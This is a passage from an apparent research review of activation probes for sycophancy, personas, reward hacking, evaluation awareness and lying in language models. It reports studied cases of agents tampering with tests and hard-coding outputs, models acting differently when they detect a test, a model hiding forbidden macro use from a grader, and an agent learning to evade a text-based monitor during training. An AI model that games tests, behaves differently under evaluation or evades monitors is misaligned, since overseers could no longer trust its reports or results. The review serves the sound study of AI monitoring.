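The early success on praise is unsurprising, because the researchers had written the praise into the responses. They varied the wording and included neutral lookalikes such as "perfectly adequate", but the probe still only had to recognise flattering text. The split between the two kinds of agreement is more interesting, because they are defined by whether the claim is true, and the model's words can be the same in both.

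That may be all the model represents. Let a be +1 if the model agrees and −1 if it disagrees, and let τ be +1 if its answer is true and −1 if it is false. Suppose the activation is

h = a·u + τ·g,

where u is a direction for agreement and g a direction for truth, at right angles to each other. With equal numbers of all four combinations, the difference in means between sycophantic agreement and everything else is (4/3)(u − g). For genuine agreement it is (4/3)(u + g). The cosine between these two directions is

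(|u|² − |g|²) / (|u|² + |g|²).

If the model hasn't yet computed whether the answer is true, the truth component g is much shorter than the agreement component u, and the cosine is close to 1. When g is as long as u, the cosine is 0. The drop from 0.99 to 0.07 requires only that g grow from about 7% to 93% of the length of u. The geometry is therefore good evidence against a single direction for all agreement, but it can be explained without a separate feature for sycophancy. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty.

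They also steered three models along each direction. In the table, the first figure is the average change in the targeted behaviour across layers, in percentage points, and the second is the largest average change in either of the other two behaviours.

| Direction | Qwen3 30B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 / 1.0 | 10.4 / 1.5 | 7.1 / 0.6 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 / 0.4 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 7.6 / 2.2 |
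| Praise | 9.3 / 0.4 | 3.9 / 0.0 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

These results probably show independent control of praise, but they are weaker evidence of independent control over the two kinds of agreement than they appear. Before steering, the model accepted every true claim and almost no false ones. Adding the sycophantic direction therefore could not raise genuine agreement, and subtracting the genuine direction could barely lower sycophantic agreement. A single direction for agreement in general would have given much the same results, raising acceptance of false claims when added and lowering acceptance of true ones when subtracted.

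A harder test used questions about popular misconceptions. The unsteered model endorsed the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its outputs, which left more room for steering to change its behaviour. The sycophantic direction changed its target behaviour 4.5 times as much as it changed the other behaviours, and the ratio for the genuine direction was 2.9. In conversations where a user kept pressing a false belief, the sycophantic direction made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for the genuine direction. These results support some independence between the directions, though less than in the controlled data.

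In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) contrasted agreement with disagreement, regardless of truth. He asked Llama 3 8B whether it agreed with each of two opposite statements, such as "Cats are better than dogs" and the reverse. On seven topics, mostly matters of taste, it usually agreed with both. When he steered the model away from agreement, its agreement on those topics fell by 89% from a baseline of 93%. On true statements, such as that the Earth is round, it fell by 14% from a baseline of 96%.

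The direction was therefore not specific to sycophancy, though it would have looked successful if tested only on sycophantic answers. The sum of agreement and truth components would also explain why the model was more likely to keep accepting the facts. Buchan's direction resembles u alone, so when he pushed against agreement, the truth component still pushed the model towards accepting that the Earth is round, while nothing comparable supported the claim about cats.

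Buchan also found that the model's activations for the two kinds of agreement occupied different subspaces. This is weaker evidence, because the sycophantic cases mostly concerned preferences and the others concerned established facts, so subject matter could explain the difference. The sycophancy depended heavily on the prompt. The model agreed with 93% of the sycophantic items when told to act as a friend in a casual conversation, but only 5% under a neutral prompt.

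### Facts and opinions

Sycophantic agreement may itself divide further, depending on whether the user presses the model to accept a falsehood or to endorse an opinion on which it had been neutral. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) built two-turn conversations of each kind. The assistant first corrected the user or stayed neutral, the user pushed back, and the model under study wrote the next reply. They then applied probes to the activation at the end of the conversation to detect whether the model had given in.

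| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC, Gemma 3 12B | AUROC, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Both | Facts | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Both | Opinions | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Whether sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions share a direction seems to depend on the model. In Gemma, one direction is nearly enough for both, and their steering vectors had a cosine of 0.84, compared with −0.11 in Llama. Probes trained on both kinds together still worked well in Llama, as jointly trained probes did for truth.

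Because the probes read finished replies, some of the gap in Llama could come from how it words the two kinds of concession. Steering provides some evidence that the difference goes beyond wording. In Llama, the opinion vector changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 percentage points, while the factual vector changed it by only 19. Applying the two vectors separately reduced opinion sycophancy to 7%, compared with 14% for a combined vector, though adjusting two strengths gives the researcher more settings to choose from.

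With one model from each family, the study can't show whether training, architecture or something else explains the contrast. (The next sections return to how a direction for capitulation varies with model size.)

### A signal in the attention heads

The probes described so far read the residual stream. Each layer adds to this stream partly through attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked which parts of a model carry the signal for one kind of sycophancy, in which the model abandons a correct answer when the user says "I don't think that's right, are you sure?"

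In Gemma 3 4B, a probe on the residual stream distinguished sycophantic from steadfast dialogues with 99.6% accuracy at layer 15, and probes on the MLP blocks reached 97.3%. Probes on attention heads were highly accurate only for a small subset of heads in the middle layers. Sycophantic replies often open with an apology, so the high accuracy may come partly from detecting a concession already in the text.

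Steering separated the components more clearly. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that became incorrect after the user's challenge.

| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Prompt telling the model to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction in attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction in the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
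| Probe direction in MLP blocks | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction in attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |

The result for Llama is convincing because the probe direction did much better than a random one in the same kind of component. The Gemma result is less convincing. The percentages fit a test set of about 164 questions, which would mean that flips fell from 35 of 86 correct answers to 31 of 90, a difference chance could easily produce. Reductions on other question sets were mostly modest. For example, Gemma's rate on ARC, a set of science questions, went from 52.4% to 51.5%.

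The useful heads attended mainly to the user's disagreement and the model's own apology, while heads with little signal spread their attention over the whole dialogue. This suggests that steering the useful heads may work by reducing the influence of the user's doubt on the second answer, but Genadi and colleagues treat the attention patterns as a correlation.

They also compared their direction with one for truthfulness from earlier work and found an average cosine similarity of −0.22. Steering Gemma towards truthfulness made its answers more accurate but hardly changed how often it abandoned correct ones. So a model seems to need something besides a stronger truth signal to resist a user's pressure, which fits the idea that sycophantic agreement combines falsehood with a tendency to agree.

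### Three modes or three prompts?

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) proposed three modes of sycophancy: agreeing out of warmth, to win approval, and to avoid conflict. They gave 948 situations involving social pressure to Gemma 2 9B, each under a persona for one of the three modes or a neutral persona. From layer 14 onwards, linear probes identified the persona with 100% accuracy.

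Identifying the modes from the responses alone was much harder. Choosing among the three modes, the neutral persona and an anti-sycophantic one, GPT-4o-mini was right 57.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It recognised the approval-seeking mode in 72% of cases but the conflict-avoiding mode in only 19%. Jain and colleagues conclude that the modes are distinct inside the model even when their outputs look alike.

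The prompts could explain the perfect separation. Each mode had one persona description, repeated word for word in every situation, and the researchers read the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had replied. The probe could therefore separate the modes just by detecting which of the four descriptions was in the prompt, and a program that matched words in the prompt would do equally well. GPT-4o-mini was given only the replies, so comparing its score with the probe's is weak evidence about hidden differences in the model's reasons for agreeing.

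Jain and colleagues subtracted the activation for the neutral persona in the same situation. This removes the effect of the situation but leaves the effect of the persona description, so it doesn't help with this problem.

A check without persona descriptions used 80 new scenarios. Twenty were neutral, and there were 20 for each of the three modes, in which the situation itself was meant to bring out the mode. The table shows how accurately probes told the three modes apart, with chance at 33%.

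| Probe | Layer 18 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on the new scenarios | 96.7% | 100% |
| Trained with persona descriptions, then applied directly | 35.0% | 45.0% |
| The same, after standardising each dataset separately | 58.3% | 81.7% |

The first row rules out persona descriptions as the only source of separation, but it introduces another confound, because a probe could tell the scenarios apart by topic. The warm scenarios involve a vulnerable person seeking reassurance, the approval-seeking ones involve the offer of a reward, and the conflict-avoiding ones involve a threat of anger or retaliation. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the separation may reflect regularities in the text of the situations, and they didn't test a classifier given only the words.

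The 81.7% transfer is the best evidence for modes that exist apart from the prompts, but it could come from shared subject matter, since the approval-seeking persona description and the rewards in the matching scenarios both mention recognition and belonging. The figure may also be inflated because layer 22 was the best of six layers on the test data.

Interventions add little evidence that the modes have separate mechanisms. Removing a mode's directions from the activations had less than 7% of the effect of removing the whole layer's output, after allowing for the effect of random directions. The three modes also shared a dominant direction and differed mainly in smaller components. A better test would use many descriptions of each persona, training on some and testing on others. It would also involve steering the model from one mode into another, which Jain and colleagues plan to do.

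### Personality directions

The Big Five is a more established list of traits from psychology: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) looked for a direction for each trait in Llama 3.3 70B. Unlike most persona vectors, these directions come from graded scores.

The researchers first had the model answer a 50-item personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano, with a short explanation of every answer. This gave each character five trait scores and a description in the character's own words. They put the descriptions into prompts, asked ten everyday questions, and recorded the activations. For each trait and layer, they then fitted

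s = w·a + b,

where s is a trait score and a is the average activation over all characters with that score. The weights w are the trait direction.

The fit is weak evidence, because it uses thousands of weights to match at most 41 different scores, the most that ten items with five possible answers each can give. Stronger evidence comes from a test on new material, in which Frising and Balcells prompted the model with adjectives that psychologists associate with the high or low end of each trait. The directions separated the two groups cleanly, and worked best in the middle to late layers.

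The directions therefore generalise from character descriptions to single adjectives, but in both cases the prompt states the personality. The test doesn't show whether the extraversion direction would detect a model that training had made more extraverted, with no description in its prompt.

Steering worked in a narrow setting. The researchers gave the model ten statements, half extraverted ("I am the life of the party") and half introverted, and asked it to pick the five that best described it. As they added more of one version of the extraversion direction, the model's choices shifted steadily from introverted to extraverted statements. Directions taken from the last token of the prompt didn't work reliably. When the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no visible effect at any strength they tried.

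Frising and Balcells saw little change in open-ended answers, such as a reply to an unhappy customer. They judged this by reading the outputs, without a numerical score, so they could have missed small effects. They suggest that a context like customer support may override the steering, as the character description did.

Other evidence suggests that the method is part of the cause. *PERSONA* (2026) reports strong results on the PersonalityBench benchmark after steering Llama 3 8B with Big Five vectors. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that these vectors came from the contrasting-prompt procedure of Chen and colleagues, with a separate vector for each end of each trait. A regression direction may steer less well than a difference in means, as Marks and Tegmark usually found for truth.

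Frising and Balcells also found that the five directions were nearly at right angles. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* attributes this mainly to the choice of traits, so it may not show that the model has five independent personality traits. Across three model families, vectors for the Big Five and for another psychological framework had an effective rank of 97–99%, meaning they pointed in almost completely independent directions, compared with 85% for an ad hoc list of traits. Psychologists designed the Big Five to capture distinct dimensions, so the descriptions and scores already contain much of that independence. Forcing the vectors to be exactly perpendicular hardly changed the model's behaviour.

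### When the model takes on another persona

Researchers usually extract trait vectors and train probes while the model acts as its default assistant. But users can ask it to adopt another persona, and a long conversation or further training may change its character. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracted trait vectors again under a range of prompted personas and found that the vector for the same trait, such as assertiveness, differed materially between personas. Larger differences between vectors were associated with differences in how well steering and probes worked.

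Even a moderate rotation could matter for monitoring. Suppose a trait shifts activations by three standard deviations along a probe's direction, and scores are normally distributed with equal variance in both classes. The probe has an AUROC of 0.98 and catches 75% of cases at a 1% false-positive rate. If the shift is just as large under another persona but has a cosine of 0.5 with the probe's direction, the score shifts by only 1.5 standard deviations. AUROC falls to 0.86, which still looks respectable, but the probe catches only 20% of cases at the same false-positive rate.

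In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B pairs of tasks, let each model choose which to carry out, and calculated a score for how much it preferred each task. A linear probe trained on activations from the default assistant predicted these scores for new tasks, with a correlation of 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. For topics left out of training, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. The researchers call the probe's weights a preference vector.

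The vector also controls Gemma's choices between tasks. Adding it to one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's moved the chance of choosing the first task from about 1% to 99% across the range of steering strengths. Random directions had no effect. The same methods produced no comparable change in Qwen, so the causal evidence comes from only one model.

Gilg and colleagues measured the preferences of other personas and applied the assistant's probe to each persona's activations. The probe's scores had a correlation of +0.24 with the evil persona's preferences, although those preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's. This suggests that the probe had learned more than what the assistant likes. Steering with the assistant's vector also worked under all six other personas, moving the chance of choosing a task from about 5% to 95% on average.

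An earlier abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* called the representation "largely shared across personas". The later version says only that "some preference information transfers", which fits the evidence better. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's preferences. The steering result is much stronger, but it shows only that steering along the same direction can shift every persona's choices. As with refusal, other directions might work too, and Gilg and colleagues don't claim that theirs is unique.

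The two findings can both be true. Personas may share part of a direction while each adds something of its own. A probe trained on one persona would then work on another, but less accurately. Gilg and colleagues found this pattern between every pair of their seven personas. A preference direction may also carry over between personas better than an assertiveness direction does, since any persona that chooses between tasks needs some way to rank them.

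A probe trained only on the default assistant may miss a trait whose direction changes with the persona. Even if the direction stays useful, the probe's score may come to mean something else. Gilg and colleagues compared activations along a preference vector for harmful responses and matched benign ones. The harmful responses scored 4.52 lower under the assistant persona but 1.15 higher under the evil persona. A monitor that treated low scores as a sign of harmful content would therefore fail under the evil persona, even though the vector correctly tracked that persona's preferences. *Where is the Mind?* makes this point about the preference vector and cites a similar finding by Lampinen and colleagues for a direction that represents whether a claim is true.

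A developer could respond by including several personas in the training data, as Mahadik and Skapars did in a different way for deception, and checking the probe's threshold under each one. This may be harder than it looks with prompted personas. Gilg and colleagues compared the default assistant in Qwen with a sadistic persona created by fine-tuning, and found that preference probes trained on one had essentially zero transfer to the other, in both directions.

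## Reward hacking and awareness of being tested

Reward hacking is scoring well by exploiting a test instead of doing the task. For example, a coding agent asked to fix a bug may pass by deleting the test that exposes it. This resembles sycophancy, in which a model pleases the user instead of answering correctly. Reward hacking is common in capable models. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of one benchmark.

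Evaluation awareness means that a model internally represents that it is being tested. If the model behaves better when it detects a test, safety tests will make it look safer than it is. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick, tentative experiment that added one line to a task, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34% without it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

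Reward hacking and awareness of being tested interest probe builders because a model's activations may represent either one even when its output doesn't mention it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had to complete a task without macros, but it used one anyway and added the variable "No_macro_used=True". Its output didn't mention a grader, but a tool that translates activations into text described the variable as a trick to mislead one.

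### A direction that accompanies cheating

*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by Leon Bergen and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire, studied Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, three of the most capable open models. Bergen's team found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs on three common benchmarks for AI agents. The category is broad, since their examples include recognising an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests and copying a memorised solution. A probe could therefore flag some of these runs by detecting evaluation awareness.

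The researchers took a difference in means over simple synthetic code examples to find a direction that accompanies the hacking. Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that language models reading the agent's chain of thought miss.

To learn what the direction represents, Bergen and colleagues searched internet text for the passages that activated it most. One described computer makers designing machines to do well on speed tests, and another described an image-processing program that cheated by hiding information it would need later. Neither passage is code, which is good evidence that the direction represents something more general than a quirk of the training examples. But it may represent the topic of cheating rather than the act. An honest agent that considers a shortcut and rejects it would also be processing that topic. The deception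 probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had a similar problem with honest confessions.

### Intention or exploitable task?

A probe could also score well by recognising tasks that invite cheating. Suppose an agent cheats in nine of ten runs on one problem and one of ten on another. A probe that detects only which problem the agent is working on has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, but 0.5 within each problem.

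Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, ruled out this explanation by calculating AUROC separately for each problem and averaging the results. They collected 173,561 runs of Qwen3 8B on programming problems. The agent could edit the visible tests in some runs but only its solution in others. A GPT-5.4 judge labelled a run positive if the final files contained tampered tests, hard-coded expected outputs, special cases for the visible inputs or code that bypassed the evaluation.

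| Detector | All problems | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes, averaged or last-token activations | 0.974 | 0.962 | 0.996 |
| Probe averaging the eight highest token scores | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| 22 features of the finished files | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Word frequencies | 0.953 | 0.946 | 0.967 |
| Qwen3 8B, prompted to judge the text | 0.785 | 0.672 | 0.995 |
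| Activation probes and file features combined | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 |

The probes clearly detect something that varies between runs on the same problem, but it need not be an intention to cheat. They read activations while the agent writes its code, so they may be detecting the shortcut in that code. The agent also may not have represented the shortcut as cheating, because the prompt had told it to pass by any means necessary or that printing the expected outputs counted as success. Without such prompts, shortcuts appeared in only 0.9% of 4,000 runs.

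Transfer was also uneven. Probes detected unfamiliar kinds of shortcut in the solution file with an AUROC of 0.99, but unfamiliar kinds of test tampering with only 0.76–0.82. In a new coding environment, a probe with learned token weights scored 0.917, while the probe that averages the eight highest token scores fell to 0.634. A probe that detects a general intention to cheat should depend less on which file the agent edits.

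Labels also affect what a probe learns. Among the test runs with editable tests, 2,478 contained a shortcut, but only 333 of those passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. When Jiang and colleagues trained detectors with only successful exploits as positives and failed attempts as negatives, the detectors detected attempts with an AUROC of 0.133–0.650, compared with 0.962–0.998 when all attempts were positives.

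In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned one version of each model on reward hacks and another on ordinary instructions, then trained a classifier to tell their activations apart. They tested it on versions trained on mixtures of the two datasets. Because the labels are based on which version produced the activations, not what the model did in a particular run, such a classifier may detect traces of the fine-tuning.

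### When reading the output is enough

In the table above, simple features of the finished files do about as well as the probes. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, an exploratory post, gives a more extreme case. In its experiment, a model with half a billion parameters trained on arithmetic with a faulty checker that also accepted a wrong answer printed in the prompt. The model soon learned to copy that answer. A linear probe detected the copying with an AUROC of 0.998, but checking whether the model's answer matched the printed one was 100% accurate.

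At the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the probe's AUROC was only 0.565. This is weak evidence against a prior intention to cheat, because if every prompt gave the model about the same chance of copying, random sampling would decide which runs cheated, and no probe on the prompt could predict them.

Probes have a clearer advantage when developers use a detector during training, because the model can learn to evade the detector. Jiang and colleagues trained agents with the reward

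R − λψ,

where R is 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 otherwise, ψ is the detector's score from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 0.5, a fully detected shortcut still earns 0.5, more than an honest failure. The penalty then left cheating at 81% of passing solutions, about the same as with no penalty. With λ = 10 the share fell to 3%.

When the word-frequency classifier was the penalty instead, the agent learned to write shortcuts with few comments. The classifier's AUROC on passing runs fell from 0.96 to 0.14, while an activation probe that was not used in the training still flagged 96% of the shortcuts. However, the agent did not learn in 240 training steps to evade the 22-feature detector, which also reads only the files.

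Simple probes can also fail during training. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), probes that used the average activation or the last token were highly sensitive to response length, and the model easily evaded them as its responses grew longer. Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, reports that a monitor built on an early version of a coding model still detected hacking after further training had amplified the behaviour. This monitor tracks how activations change over a response instead of using a single direction.

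### Probing for evaluation awareness

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B. Their preferred training set has 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", each answered once with "Yes" and once with "No". The probe is the difference between the mean activations at the "Yes" and "No" answers. To score a new prompt, they projected each token's activation onto this direction and averaged the results.

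The researchers tested the probe on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half from tests and half from ordinary use. Its AUROC was 0.816 at layer 23 of 80. Random directions scored 0.517, prompt length 0.584 and a count of special characters 0.598. A probe trained on that dataset reached 0.829. These scores are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the layers using the same 400 prompts.

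Nguyen and colleagues found that the probe classified 100% of insider-trading prompts, 94% of sandbagging prompts and 81% of role-playing prompts as tests. Researchers use scenarios like these to evaluate deception probes, so the model may represent these scenarios as artificial. But the probe also gave test-like scores to real users' mathematics questions that resembled benchmark problems.

### Awareness or the format of a test?

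Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated a prompt's context (test or real use) from its format in Llama 3.1 8B. She rewrote real users' requests as benchmark items, for example by adding four answer options. For tests in a casual format, she used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark. She trained one probe only on benchmark questions and ordinary chat, and another on all four kinds of prompt. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test.

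| Prompt | Probe trained on benchmarks and chat | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The probe trained on benchmarks and chat had learned to distinguish prompts by format. Devbunova concludes that separating format from context during training lets a probe learn context, but the probe trained this way may have learned where the prompts came from. All of the ordinary requests, and none of the tests, came from one collection of chats. An opening line of casual dialogue gives a model little reason to suspect a test, so a score of 100% on such lines probably shows that the probe detects the source of the prompt rather than the model's awareness.

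Her criticism applies less directly to Nguyen and colleagues' probe, because both of its training classes contain the same questions. Format could still influence its scores on new prompts, as the mathematics questions suggest.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found that format also explains much of what models say when asked whether a transcript is a test. On Devbunova's prompts, the AUROC of Gemma 2 9B's answers fell from 0.676 to 0.508. Probes were more robust, and one trained on the original Situational Awareness prompts kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on reworded versions of held-out prompts, even though the rewording reduced the accuracy of Gemma's own answers from 57.5% to 33.8%. This rules out exact phrasing as the signal, but rewording preserves each prompt's subject, which may still differ between tests and ordinary use.

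### Does it grow with model size?

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied Nguyen and colleagues' method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They measured how far each model's best probe was from chance and concluded that this distance follows a power law, which has the form

|AUROC − 0.5| = aNᵏ,

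where N is the number of parameters. They show a smoothed trend line but state no exponent k. The relation can't hold indefinitely, because the distance can't exceed 0.5. Taking the best layer also favours large models, which have more layers to choose from.

The evidence within model families is thin. Gemma 3 is the only family in the main analysis with more than two named sizes, and its largest model departed from the family's pattern. The Qwen models, which didn't follow the trend, were excluded on the grounds that benchmark data may have contaminated them. The result also depends on how the prompt is formatted, since GPT-OSS 20B had a much higher peak with its default chat template than with two alternatives.

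*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) repeated the test with more sizes per family and included Qwen 2.5. In the table, a depth of 0 is the start of the model and 1 is the end. The last column gives the model's accuracy when asked directly whether each prompt was a test.

| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
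|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 52% |

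With 200 prompts of each kind, sampling error gives each AUROC a margin of about ±0.05, so some of the unevenness in Qwen could be noise. The decline in Gemma is too large to be noise. Two checks found no sign that the models had memorised the test prompts. Manek used different models from Chaudhary and colleagues, so both sets of measurements may be right, but together they don't support a universal power law. Nayan and colleagues also found their strongest probe signal on these prompts in the smallest Llama model.

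The peak at 2–3% of the way through the larger Qwen models is another reason to suspect surface features. The first layer or two have done little processing, so a probe there may only be detecting words. Manek suggests instead that larger models may represent the context more abstractly and make it available earlier.

Training seems to affect how well models recognise tests more than size does. Nayan and colleagues asked 37 models to identify tests and found that AUROC rose by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters, while instruction tuning added 0.05–0.17 within a family. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that training also improved probes in two Olmo 3 models. A probe could already separate tests from ordinary prompts in the base models. It improved significantly after supervised fine-tuning, then changed little.

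### Awareness that the model does not voice

Heidari and colleagues built their probe from 16 pairs of prompts that announced either a real user or an AI evaluator. At the best layer, its AUROC exceeded 0.7 in all six models. But when the models answered 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark, a judge model found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses.

Across prompts, the correlation between the probe's score and the judge's never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no higher than the peak for random directions. This is weak, but only 6% of responses show any awareness of being tested, so even a probe that ranked all of them first would have a correlation of only about 0.41.

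Adding the evaluation direction made Qwen3 8B and two Olmo 3 models more often mention being tested. This may be little more than priming, since the direction came from prompts that contained the word "evaluator". Nguyen and colleagues told a model to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, then tried steering it. Steering with their probe directions recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, whereas adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the model was deployed recovered 83%.

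Anthropic also found evidence of evaluation awareness with a different method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. They did not have to specify evaluation awareness in advance. In a scenario that gave Claude a chance to blackmail an engineer, Claude declined without mentioning a test, but one description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

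For a systematic test, they took 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript as showing awareness of being tested if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten Claude never voiced any suspicion. They flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the share of flagged transcripts or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations tested.

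The agreement between these checks makes unspoken awareness plausible, but the percentages are not estimates of how often Claude believed it was being tested. The descriptions often contain invented details, and a false mention of a test in one description per thousand would flag about 5% of transcripts. The measure can also undercount awareness. In the blackmail scenario, it detected awareness less often than Claude voiced it, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens usually missed the short passage where Claude mentioned it.

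## How model size and probe training data change the results

Much of the evidence on probes comes from models small enough to study with modest compute. In larger models, a trait might be easier for a probe to detect, its geometry might be simpler, or its direction might have more effect on behaviour. These changes need not occur together. For example, a larger model could separate lies from honest answers more cleanly while spreading the difference over more directions.

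Size is also a poor measure of capability. Cooney and colleagues ranked models by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which measures general capability. Llama 3.3 70B scores 14 on it, the same as Qwen3 4B, while the newer Qwen 3.5 4B scores 27. They trained the same kind of deception probe on both Qwen models, which have about the same number of parameters. Its balanced accuracy was 0.64 on Qwen3 4B and 0.89 on Qwen 3.5 4B. A trend across models of different ages may therefore be due as much to better training as to size.

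### Prompted lies in 31 models

Cooney and colleagues ran their scaling experiment on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, using Varied Deception, their test of prompted lies about trivia. Each model answered every question twice, once under one of 64 system prompts that encouraged honesty and once under one of 64 that encouraged lying. The researchers trained separate probes for each model and chose the layer and type of classifier using questions and prompts that were not in the test.

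All four of their detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The rank correlation between balanced accuracy and the capability index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 would mean that every step up the index brought better detection and 0 would mean no tendency either way. Averaging their figures over three bands of the index shows where the improvement happens:

| Detector | Index 9–30 (14 models) | Index 31–42 (10 models) | Index 44–54 (7 models) |
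|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Reasoning judge | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The two probes improve mainly between the first and second bands, then level off. Some of the judge's improvement comes from having more text to assess rather than from better lie detection. Its lowest scores, between 0.53 and 0.60, were on Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma 3 models, which don't write out their reasoning before they answer.

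The trend is also uneven within families. In the four Gemma 4 models, from smallest to largest, the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy rose from 0.79 to 0.83, 0.91 and 0.95. The Did-You-Lie probe's went from 0.76 to 0.82, 0.77 and 0.68 on the same models. In Qwen3, the Apollo probe did better on the 14-billion-parameter model (0.87) than on the 32-billion-parameter one (0.74). When monitoring a particular model, the choice of probe may matter more than the model's size.

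On GLM 5.1, one of the most capable models in the set, the best single-layer detector reached 0.91, despite heavy tuning of its data and design. If such a probe flagged 1% of honest answers, it would miss about one lie in six. Cooney and colleagues conclude that this is too unreliable for confident claims about what a model believes. The Apollo probe reached 0.95 on three other models, so 0.91 isn't a general limit for single-layer probes. A score of 1.0 may not be attainable, because some of the lying prompts involve role-play and may have led a model to adopt the false belief.

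The experiment covered only prompted lies. Cooney and colleagues trained models to lie, but they started from two models of the same size, so it is unknown whether detection of trained lies also improves with capability.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, compared model sizes within two families, Llama 3 (1 to 405 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (0.6 to 32 billion). They always probed the middle layer, so that larger models would not benefit from having more layers to choose from. Their dataset, DolusChat, pairs a truthful and a deceptive response to the same question, and the system prompt contains the facts that show which is which.

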